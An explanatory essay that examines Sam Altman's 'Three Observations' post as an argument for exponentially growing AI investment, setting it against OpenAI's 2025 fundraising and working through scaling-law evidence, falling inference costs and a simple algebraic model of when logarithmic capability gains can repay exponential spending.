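# Altman's "Three Observations" as an argument for exponentially growing AI investment

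## The February 2025 post and the money OpenAI was raising

*Three Observations* is a short essay that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Altman admits that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and uses it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Most of the essay is about how such systems may affect work, prices and inequality. Near the beginning, Altman briefly makes three numbered claims about the economics of AI and concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. When he published the essay, OpenAI was negotiating what became the largest funding round any private company had raised until then.

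### The three claims and the conclusion

Altman's first claim is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly means training compute (the computing power used to build a model), data, and inference compute (the computing power a finished model uses to answer). He adds that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He bases this on the scaling laws, which are relationships researchers have measured between the resources used for a model and the size of its errors.

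The base-10 logarithm, or log, of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get that number, so the log of 100 is 2. Suppose that a model's level of intelligence is the log of the number of dollars spent on it. Then $100 million buys a level of 8, $1 billion a level of 9, and $10 billion a level of 10. The first one-level increase costs an extra $900 million and the second an extra $9 billion. (A different base would change the size of a step, but each step would still multiply the spending by the same factor.) A company that wants to climb one level a year must therefore spend ten times as much each year as the year before, which, taken alone, would discourage investors.

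Altman's second claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price developers pay per token, a fragment of a model's output text. He writes that it fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months.

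The third observation is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." A quantity grows exponentially when each equal step multiplies it by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. It grows super-exponentially when the factor itself keeps rising, as in 1, 10, 1,000, 1,000,000. By this claim, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the benefit to society by more than the previous step did.

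The second sentence of the same item gives the conclusion about money. Altman calls it "a consequence of this" and writes that he and his colleagues "see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop" in "the near future". He gives no derivation. To supply one, a reader has to take the cost of each step from the first claim, compare it with the step's value, and assume that investors will collect enough of that value to be repaid. The wording is also weaker than it may first seem, because someone can see no reason for investment to stop without having shown a reason for it to continue.

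The rest of the essay does little to fill the gap. Altman asks readers to imagine a software-engineering agent with the skill of a fairly junior colleague, then 1,000 such agents, then a million. But this example shows the effect of using more AI at a fixed level of ability, while the third claim is about raising that level. He also suggests that AI may resemble the transistor, a discovery that spread into almost every part of the economy and whose gains are "very widely distributed". He remarks that people do not think much about transistor companies. This comparison is encouraging for society, but an investor might reasonably ask what it implies for the company that does the spending.

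### Stargate, DeepSeek and the SoftBank round

On 21 January 2025 Altman appeared at the White House with Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, to present Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank was responsible for the financing and OpenAI for operations. The initial equity funders were SoftBank, the software company Oracle, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, and OpenAI itself, so OpenAI had to find part of the money.

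The day before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek presented its technology as far cheaper than that of its American rivals, and investors began to doubt that good AI needed so many expensive chips. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by just under 17%, erasing $593 billion of market value, a record one-day loss for any company, according to the wire report in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune's (2025) account of the selloff, which came six days after the Stargate announcement, also included Oracle.

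News of OpenAI's fundraising broke in the same week. The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI in talks to raise up to US$40b in new funding* (2025) reported that SoftBank would lead the round, at a "pre-money" valuation of $260 billion. That figure excludes the new investment, so raising the full $40 billion would value the company at $300 billion. In October 2024 investors had valued it at $157 billion. An early CNBC report, published by NBC New York as *OpenAI in talks to raise funding* (2025), gave a valuation of up to $340 billion and said some of the money might go to Stargate. By Friday 7 February SoftBank was close to finalising the deal at $260 billion, according to CNBC's *Softbank set to invest $40 billion in OpenAI at $260 billion valuation* (2025).

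Altman's post appeared two days after that. It does not mention DeepSeek, but the second observation works as an answer to the sell-off all the same. If the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year as a matter of course, a cheap and capable model is roughly what one should expect, and lower prices should bring in more users. (Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had published an essay on DeepSeek with a similar message in late January.)

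The two companies signed on 31 March. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion in funding at a $300 billion valuation, which included the new money, and listed computing infrastructure among its uses. Fortune's *OpenAI has raised a truly staggering amount of money* (2025) called it the largest round on record for a private company and, citing CNBC, reported that about $18 billion of it was set aside for Stargate.

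SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a first payment of $10 billion in April and a second of up to $30 billion in December. The second would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year or, in certain circumstances, by early 2026. SoftBank planned for other investors to supply $10 billion of the total, and it expected to borrow for the April payment.

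OpenAI received the full amount. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) dates the last payment to 26 December 2025. By then, SoftBank had invested $30 billion under the agreement and co-investors had invested $11 billion, for a total of $41 billion. SoftBank held about 11% of the company.

### The version for the Senate

On 8 May 2025, between the signing and the final payment, Altman gave the US Senate's commerce committee a revised set of claims. His written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Altman, 2025), offered "three scaling principles". It keeps the logarithm and the tenfold yearly fall in cost, with the same GPT-4 example, but changes the rest of the argument.

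Altman no longer listed the claim about value separately. He folded it into the first principle, where it supports a new conclusion, that "further investment will lead to further gains, and further benefits to society". He also described the scaling laws more firmly, calling them "incredibly precise" where he had called them "accurate" in February. He was more cautious about the super-exponential growth of value, which he had listed as an observation in February and now introduced with "We believe that".

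The new conclusion is much easier to defend than the old one. A logarithm never stops rising, so more spending always brings some gain if the first principle holds. On the scale above, a developer who goes from $10 billion to $11 billion moves from level 10 to about 10.04. The new conclusion doesn't address whether that gain is worth a billion dollars. The February sentence on exponentially increasing investment at least implied an answer, but the testimony omits that sentence.

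Altman reused its phrasing in his new third principle, that AI models improve in less and less time. He told the senators that computers once needed about 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark (a standard test), later needed five, and now need one or two, and that "we see no reason why those advances will stop in the near future". In February he had seen no reason for investment to stop. The change matters because the benchmark claim is about how quickly AI improves, not about the return on money. Computers can beat humans on new tests sooner every year even while each dollar buys less improvement, if spending grows quickly enough.

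Altman made the request immediately afterwards, writing, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it." He then turned to Stargate and to a programme under which OpenAI would help other countries build data centres in exchange for their investment in Stargate.

### The charge that the post was a pitch

Reporters connected the essay with the fundraising within hours. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) quoted the line about "arbitrary amounts of money" and said it explained OpenAI's talks to raise $40 billion. TechCrunch's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025) made the same link but qualified it with "perhaps".

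Fuller versions of this criticism predate the post. In October 2024, the media scholar David Karpf discussed an earlier Altman essay in *The Atlantic*. That essay, *The Intelligence Age*, had appeared about a week before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round. *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (Karpf, 2024) argued that OpenAI's primary product is stories. Karpf summarized the recurring Silicon Valley story as "Spend billions now; make trillions later!" and traced it through the dot-com boom, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, made a similar argument that year in *The Sam Altman Playbook*. He described a speaking tour meant "to raise money and raise valuations" by a man with little new to sell except "vision and promise". The pattern they described, an expansive essay close to a large round, also fits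 February 2025 well.

Some details of the deal support their reading. The price was nearly settled by 9 February, and SoftBank had little need of a blog post to persuade it. But SoftBank still had $10 billion to place with other investors, and was only starting to talk to them at the end of March. Altman himself has since tied the argument to financing. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post from that September, Altman (2025) promised news of how OpenAI would pay for its data centres and called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".

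Other details fit less well with reading the post as a pitch to investors. An AI summit of governments was about to open in Paris, and OpenAI's first television commercial ran during the Super Bowl on the day of the post. In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the essay read like official talking points, but he could not decide what it was for and allowed that Altman might simply have been putting his thoughts in order. The comparison with the transistor would also be odd in a prospectus. According to Insurance Journal, Altman told reporters at a dinner in August 2025 that investors as a whole were "overexcited" about AI, though he also said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

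Even if the critics are right about the motive, the three claims could still be true. Critics also have positions to protect. Marcus had been arguing since March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and Altman had publicly mocked him for it. Ten days after the post, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, objected that about half a trillion dollars rested on scaling laws that were "mere observations" and might not last. That is a fair point about the first claim, whatever Altman's motive. Marcus also told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new capital at a valuation of $852 billion.

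Moreover, the reasoning did not originate with someone who was raising money. Four weeks before Altman's post, the philosopher Toby Ord, who had no comparable stake, allowed in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that financial returns might grow fast enough to justify enormous spending, even though that spending improves intelligence so little. Altman presented this possibility as an observation, which needs data to support it.

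A conflict of interest gives readers good reason to ask for those data. Altman supports his claim about falling costs with a price comparison that anyone can check, and he refers only generally to published research for the logarithm. He gives no figure, source or unit of measurement for the value of each further step of intelligence, although his conclusion about investment is drawn from that claim alone. He also does not say how much of the value would reach OpenAI or its investors, or how long "the near future" lasts. OpenAI was better placed than almost anyone to supply some of this information, because it knew what each of its models had cost to train and run, and what customers had paid to use it.

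## When logarithmic gains can repay exponential spending

Researchers had been publishing relevant measurements for five years when Altman wrote that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources. Their results are roughly logarithmic on most tests of ability, but they do not measure what the gains are worth. Exponential spending pays only if value rises steeply enough with each level of intelligence, and simple algebra shows how steep that rise must be.

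### The evidence for a logarithm

The best-known scaling laws come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports an experiment run largely at OpenAI. The researchers trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and measured how well each one predicted the next token of a text. They measured error as the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, so halving it took about a million times the compute. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude, though the researchers noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

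This result concerns errors in predicting text, which is not what customers pay for. A model with a lower loss usually does better at mathematics or programming, but the formula doesn't show how much better. Altman's step from loss to "intelligence" therefore also needs evidence from tests of ability.

OpenAI had published some of that evidence itself in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, a reasoning model of the same kind as DeepSeek's R1. Two charts plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, against the compute used in training and in answering. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. On the 2024 exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% by taking the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93%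 when a scoring function chose among 1,000. Using roughly a thousand times as much compute for answering raised accuracy by 19 percentage points.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 eighteen days after Altman's post, which let outsiders judge the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. In The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen says the model is at "that next order of magnitude". Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that its pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) used ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, and that "everything is a little bit better". The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, extrapolated from the benchmark scores of earlier models and found GPT-4.5 on or slightly above the trend.

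So the gain was about as predicted. But developers had to pay $75 per million input tokens for it, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and voters in Karpathy's informal poll preferred GPT-4o's answers in four of five rounds. The poll is weak evidence, but it shows how a predictable gain in test scores can still be hard to sell.

In February 2026, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson published a much larger study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

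The gains were predictable only on average. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after accounting for developer and release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th percentile to perform equally well.

The smaller gain near the top of the scale is typical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes benchmark scores as roughly S-shaped when plotted against compute, so a straight line fits only the middle of the curve. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that most models trained with little compute did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above a certain level of training compute, each tenfold increase added about 12 percentage points to accuracy.

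New methods can also improve performance at every level of compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and reasoning models appeared at about that time. Some of that speed may not last. Developers began with very little compute for reasoning training and could expand it quickly, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that its growth would eventually slow to the rate for training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

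In late 2026, a logarithm still fairly describes how capability grows with compute when methods stay the same. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each new level of capability takes ten times the resources, Anthropic is gaining about 0.6 of a level a year and OpenAI about 0.5, before any gain from better methods.

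### How steeply value must rise

Let R be the resources spent, in dollars, and R0 the amount that buys level 0. The first observation then reads

I = log10(R/R0)

where I is the level of intelligence. Now suppose that each level multiplies value by the same factor, 10^k. If V0 is the value at level 0,

V = V0 · 10^(kI)

Since 10^I is just R/R0, the two lines combine into

V = V0 · (R/R0)^k

Value grows as resources R raised to the power k, the return exponent. Dividing by R gives value per dollar, which is proportional to (R/R0)^(k−1) and rises with spending only if k is above 1. One more level costs ten times as much, so it has to be worth more than ten times as much for value per dollar to rise.

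The return can therefore fall even when value grows exponentially. If k is 0.8, each level multiplies value by about 6.3, but the value per dollar drops by 37%.

Altman claimed super-exponential growth, which no single k can describe because k itself keeps rising. In the long run, this is more than his conclusion needs, since a constant k of 1.1 would already make value per dollar grow indefinitely. But it may not be enough at any given moment, because a rising k can still be below 1. *Three Observations* does not indicate how large k is now or when it might pass 1.

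In an invented example, a developer spends $1 billion at level 0, $10 billion at level 1, $100 billion at level 2 and $1,000 billion at level 3. In case A, the value at level I is 2·10^(0.8I) billion dollars, so k stays at 0.8. In case B, it is 0.5·10^(0.8I + 0.1I²) billion dollars, which grows super-exponentially.

| Level | Spending ($bn) | Value, case A ($bn) | Per dollar, case A | Value, case B ($bn) | Per dollar, case B |
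|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.6 | 1.26 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 100 | 79.6 | 0.80 | 50.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 502.4 | 0.50 | 997.6 | 1.00 |

Case A starts with a comfortable profit but is losing money by level 2. Case B loses money at levels 0, 1 and 2, and about breaks even at level 3. If the developer pays for each level in turn, it has lost about $57 billion by the time it reaches level 3. At level 4 it would make more than $3 for every dollar spent, but would have to spend $10 trillion.

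An investor looking at the accounts at level 2 would prefer case A, where a dollar still brings in 80 cents rather than 50. Poor returns so far do not refute a super-exponential claim, so the claim is hard to test and being wrong about it is costly.

### The premises Altman left out

The two cases differ in their starting points as well as their slopes, and Altman's post gives no starting point. The starting point matters because an investor deciding whether to spend more should look at the return on the next dollar, which in this model equals k times the average return. In case A, the next dollar stops paying for itself at about $10.5 billion of spending. The developer is still profitable overall at that point, but going on to level 2 would cost another $90 billion and add only $67 billion of value.

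If case A had started with $20 of value per dollar instead of $2, with the same k of 0.8, extra spending would keep paying for itself for five more levels, a further hundred-thousandfold increase in spending. So Altman's conclusion about "the near future" could hold without super-exponential value, or even a k above 1, if the initial surplus were large enough. But he would then have to show that the surplus exists.

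V is the value to society, but investors are repaid only from the share that the developer captures. At level 3 of case B, a developer that captured 20% would spend $1,000 billion and take in about $200 billion.

In the February 2025 podcast interview *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of Microsoft where the value in AI would be created. Nadella concluded from Altman's formula that "whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner". He was referring to hyperscalers, the owners of very large data centres, which include Microsoft. Logarithmic gains benefit a company that sells computing power because its customers must buy ten times as much for each step of progress, but the customers benefit only if each step is worth the price.

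Nadella was more careful than Altman about that second part. He expected the big winners to be the industries that use AI rather than technology companies. Patel argued that if AI made a $100 trillion world economy grow by 10% a year, it would add $10 trillion annually, and asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that he used Microsoft's revenue from running models as a "governor" on investment. He also predicted that the industry would build too much, and looked forward to leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028 as prices fell.

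By mid-2026 there was little sign of a glut. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an estimate that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. That suggests a shortage of computing power, though the dates Nadella gave have not yet arrived.

Investors also have to wait for their returns. Suppose every dollar spent brings back two dollars a year later, which is an excellent return, and spending quadruples each year. This year's revenue is then twice last year's spending, which covers only half of this year's spending. The company has to raise the other half elsewhere, and that gap quadruples every year while the growth lasts. The chips also lose value in the meantime. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a 2026 blog essay by just a tourist, describes developers as racing a "depreciation clock", since they must reach the profitable levels before their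 hardware is obsolete and their debts fall due.

Even a developer with a k well above 1 may be unable to buy the power and chips, or to borrow the money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year and argues that markedly accelerating compute production would require dramatic economic changes. Another tenfold increase across the industry would bring spending to nearly $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of Patel's round figure for the world economy.

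### Is the value curve steep enough?

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is defined as the inverse of the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and the data required as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow that fast. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but Ord thinks they don't change the shape of the curve.

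Ord's figures depend on the choice of measure. On the chart Ord uses, a million times more compute lowers the loss from 6 to 3. In the units of the 2020 experiment, a loss of 6 means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among about 400 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 reduces that to about 20 tokens. Ord counts this as a doubling of accuracy, but one could equally call it a twentyfold cut in uncertainty. Either is a modest return on a millionfold increase in compute, so the conclusion that scaling is poor still holds. But the example also shows that "intelligence" has no natural unit, and that the value of k depends on what people will pay for rather than on any technical measure.

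Ord accepts that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures do. If returns grow faster than linearly with resources (k above 1), the Forethought essay predicts that a few companies will each invest as much as they can, until power, chips or training data run out. The industry looks rather like that, but it would look the same if the companies merely believed that k was above 1.

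The most common reason for expecting value to rise steeply with ability is that work has thresholds, so a small gain in ability can add a lot of value at once. A self-driving car that is almost safe is a liability. A coding assistant that can handle ten-minute tasks is a convenience, as just a tourist points out, while one that works reliably for several hours and recovers from its own errors can take over a whole assignment.

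That explains well why k might be very high at a threshold, but between thresholds k would be close to zero. The next threshold may not be near, and crossing it may not bring a larger gain. The essay's formula, which its author calls a toy equation, makes value proportional to compute. This means k is exactly 1 and value per dollar stays constant, so the formula supports further spending only if the spending already returns more than it costs.

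AI models have also yet to reach some important thresholds. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch's capability index.

A second reason is that the eventual gains could be large enough to justify enormous costs. Ord suggests that AI could eventually replace more than half of all human labour and bring forward scientific advances that would otherwise have taken centuries. But this shows only that value would be very high at some distant level of intelligence, whereas Altman claims that each step is worth more than the last. The savings from replacing labour also cannot exceed what that labour costs, so value could keep accelerating only if AI made the economy much larger.

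The third possibility is that AI systems will improve AI. This would make each level cheaper rather than more valuable, because a company whose models discover better methods could reach the next level without spending ten times as much. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median forecast of about a millionfold gain in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) in the first year after AI takes over the research from people. That is six levels on the scale used here, with no increase in spending. If the forecast is even roughly right, the k of today's models is a poor guide to the returns on reaching that point. But it is still a forecast, and an investor who relies on it is betting on a single event rather than on a steady curve.

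A simple objection applies to all three. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of the software tasks (in human working time) that they complete with a 50% success rate. Employers pay people by the hour, so a model with twice the time horizon might be worth only twice as much.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's research compute, counted in operations rather than dollars, had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. If value is proportional to the time horizon, k is roughly 1. With methods held fixed, it would be lower. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, which leaves more compute responsible for only about half of the growth. Developers use compute to find those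 algorithms, however, so a company setting its whole research budget may reasonably count both halves. In two families of models that each kept the same methods, the horizon also levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes.

Hourly pay is a crude measure of value. An employer using thousands of assistants limited to ten-minute tasks would have to divide a month-long project into pieces and check each one. A model that can complete the whole project saves that work, but if it fails half the time on projects that long, it also needs a good deal of checking.

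Revenue growth gives another rough estimate of k. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI*, Anthropic's revenue had been growing sevenfold a year since July 2025, and OpenAI's had been growing 3.4-fold a year since it first reached $1 billion. Compared with their fourfold and threefold growth in compute spending, these rates imply a k of about 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.1 for OpenAI. The estimates favour Altman's argument, but the periods do not match, and revenue also grows when new customers adopt existing models or when falling costs open new uses. A k above 1 also means only that revenue per dollar of compute is rising, which can continue for years before revenue covers the cost of the compute.

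## What falling costs add to the argument and take away from it

Altman's claim about falling costs seems to soften his claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. If a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper every year, a developer can reach each new level without spending ten times as much as it did on the last. But the price the developer can charge for each level falls too, and a rival who waits a year can reach the same level for much less. Whether falling costs help an investor depends on how fast they fall and who keeps the savings.

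### The 150-fold figure

Altman's evidence was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the list prices do not support that figure. The table takes GPT-4's prices from *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, GPT-4o's from VentureBeat, and those of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024).

| Model | Release | Input ($ per million tokens) | Output ($ per million tokens) | Fall since GPT-4 (input / output) |
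|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30 | 60 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 15 | 6-fold / 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 200-fold / 100-fold |

The midpoint of 200 and 100 is 150, so Altman probably had GPT-4o mini in mind. But his claim is about a given level of AI, and the smaller model only roughly matched GPT-4. It scored 82% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4 scored 86%. It did better than GPT-4 on a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

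The two comparisons give yearly price drops on either side of tenfold. A 150-fold drop in 16 months is about 43-fold a year. For a customer who sends three input tokens for every output token, GPT-4o cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 had 14 months earlier, a drop of about fourfold a year.

In 2025, Epoch AI compared prices more systematically, tracking how quickly the price of matching an older model's score fell on six benchmarks. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and was 40-fold for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. The fastest falls came in the latest year of data, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last. On MMLU, the first model in its data to match GPT-4 for under a dollar per million tokens was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released four days before Altman's post. The price had fallen about 200-fold in 23 months, or 16-fold a year. Altman's example was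 wrong, but his tenfold rate was, if anything, low by the evidence of early 2025.

### Price per token and cost per task

Reasoning models use many more tokens per question, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and about 12-fold a year on AIME mathematics problems. The central estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold a year, but it was based on so few models that the cost may not have fallen at all.

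Costs also fell at different rates for different levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7.

Efficiency explains only part of the fall in prices. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so hosts have to sell access to it at close to cost. On the AIME problems, the price of a given score fell 4.7-fold a year among open-weight models, compared with 11.7-fold among all models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap in cases like this to competition. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better algorithms lowered prices about threefold a year. The distinction matters to an investor because greater efficiency cuts a developer's costs as well as its prices, while competition cuts only the prices.

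Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the bill rises tenfold. A customer who always wants the best model can therefore pay more each year even as every existing level of performance gets cheaper.

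Figures from 2026 suggest that list prices are falling more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices had dropped about 600-fold since 2020, but that prices were halving only every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. The models in each class keep improving, however, so the price of a fixed level of ability may still be falling much faster.

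Some list prices have even gone up. Willison noted that Google had scheduled its prices for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, to double on 1 December 2026, to $4 for input and $20 for output. The two cost the same per token, but Google says that Argon needs fewer tokens per turn, which makes it cheaper to use.

Altman now measures the fall in cost per task. In an October 2026 podcast interview, published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), he said that OpenAI could become ten times more efficient every year at turning compute into useful results. He estimated that its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, cost roughly $10 million, and bet that OpenAI could produce it again a year later for a hundredth of that. This is a forecast about one exceptional task. For ordinary benchmarks, the best guide is the range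 of 5-fold to 10-fold from Gundlach and colleagues, and Altman's tenfold figure is at the top of it.

### How efficiency helps the case for spending

If similar savings reach training, they change what a budget can buy. Let E be the efficiency with which a developer uses its resources, starting at 1. The developer's effective compute is then E times R, and the level of intelligence becomes

I = log10(E · R/R0)

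If E rises tenfold a year, a developer with a flat budget would gain one level a year, and a developer whose budget also grows tenfold a year would gain two.

Altman's claim is about the cost of using models, however, and estimates of how fast training costs fall are lower. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better algorithms and hardware together made training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a flat budget gains 0.6 of a level a year, and a budget that grows tenfold each year gains 1.6.

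A developer with a flat budget might not get the full benefit of falling costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain was about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9% a year. A developer that already trains very large models would do better than that, but one that stops growing could miss part of the progress that the averages suggest.

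Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that scaling cannot continue without efficiency gains. Lu separates the "logical compute" in a scaling law, meaning the calculations that a model's training implies, from the time and power needed to carry them out. The law determines how much logical compute a lower loss takes, while efficiency determines how much time and power that compute requires. Because each further reduction in loss takes disproportionately more compute, the time and power required soon become unsustainable unless efficiency keeps doubling.

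Lu's formula shows how much depends on the pace. Part of the loss is irreducible, and for a developer with a flat yearly budget the share of the remainder still left after t years is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)

where β is the number of efficiency doublings a year and κ is the exponent of the scaling law, which Lu sets at 0.063 for illustration. With no gains in efficiency, three years of spending remove about 8% of the reducible loss. A doubling every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, raises that to 11%, and a tenfold gain every year raises it to 32%. Ever-larger budgets could do the same work, but not for many more tenfold steps, so Lu is persuasive that Altman's first observation needs something like his second.

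Amodei argued that rapid efficiency gains do not reduce spending on training, because smarter models are worth so much that the savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". A company that finds a way to train the same model for half the money spends its original budget, or a larger one, on a better model. Amodei offered this as a description of how companies behave, and it fits the growth in their spending since then.

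The model of value from the previous section helps to explain the behaviour. Suppose that value is proportional to effective compute raised to the power k, the return exponent, and that k lies between 0 and 1. The developer should keep spending until the next dollar no longer pays for itself, and greater efficiency moves that point further out. The best budget turns out to grow in proportion to

E^(k/(1−k))

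A fourfold gain in efficiency makes the best budget four times as large if k is 0.5, and 256 times as large if k is 0.8, which is more than any developer could raise.

Growing investment can therefore make sense with a k below 1 if efficiency grows exponentially, even without a large initial surplus. Altman's claim about costs would have supported his argument better than his claim about value. But this calculation assumes that the developer still earns as much from each level as before, however cheap that level becomes for everyone else.

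### The case for waiting

If a level of AI costs $100 billion to reach today and costs fall tenfold a year, reaching it will cost $10 billion next year. Buying it now makes sense only if having it a year early earns more than $90 billion, before counting interest on the money. Even at Amodei's slower fourfold rate, it would cost $25 billion next year, and having it early would still have to earn more than $75 billion.

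OpenAI faced a smaller version of the same choice with its Navier–Stokes proof. If Altman wins his bet, OpenAI paid about $10 million for a proof it could have had a year later for $100,000. He defended the expense as exploration. Nobody at OpenAI knew how many agents to use on such a problem, how capable each should be or how long to let them work. Later proofs cost much less on average because the company had learned how to do it from the first attempts.

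That defence exposes a weakness in the argument for waiting, which depends on costs falling with time alone. Developers produce much of the saving by experimenting, so if all of them waited, costs would fall far more slowly. A single company can still wait while others pay for the discoveries. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older at a good deal lower cost, though not nearly as low as people had suggested. He also expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's improvements soon. The savings spread in both directions, which is good for progress but lets competitors benefit from work they didn't finance.

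According to Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models trail the best models by a few months to a year. That leaves a leading developer little time to collect $90 billion, because customers can switch or demand a lower price once a rival offers the same level of capability.

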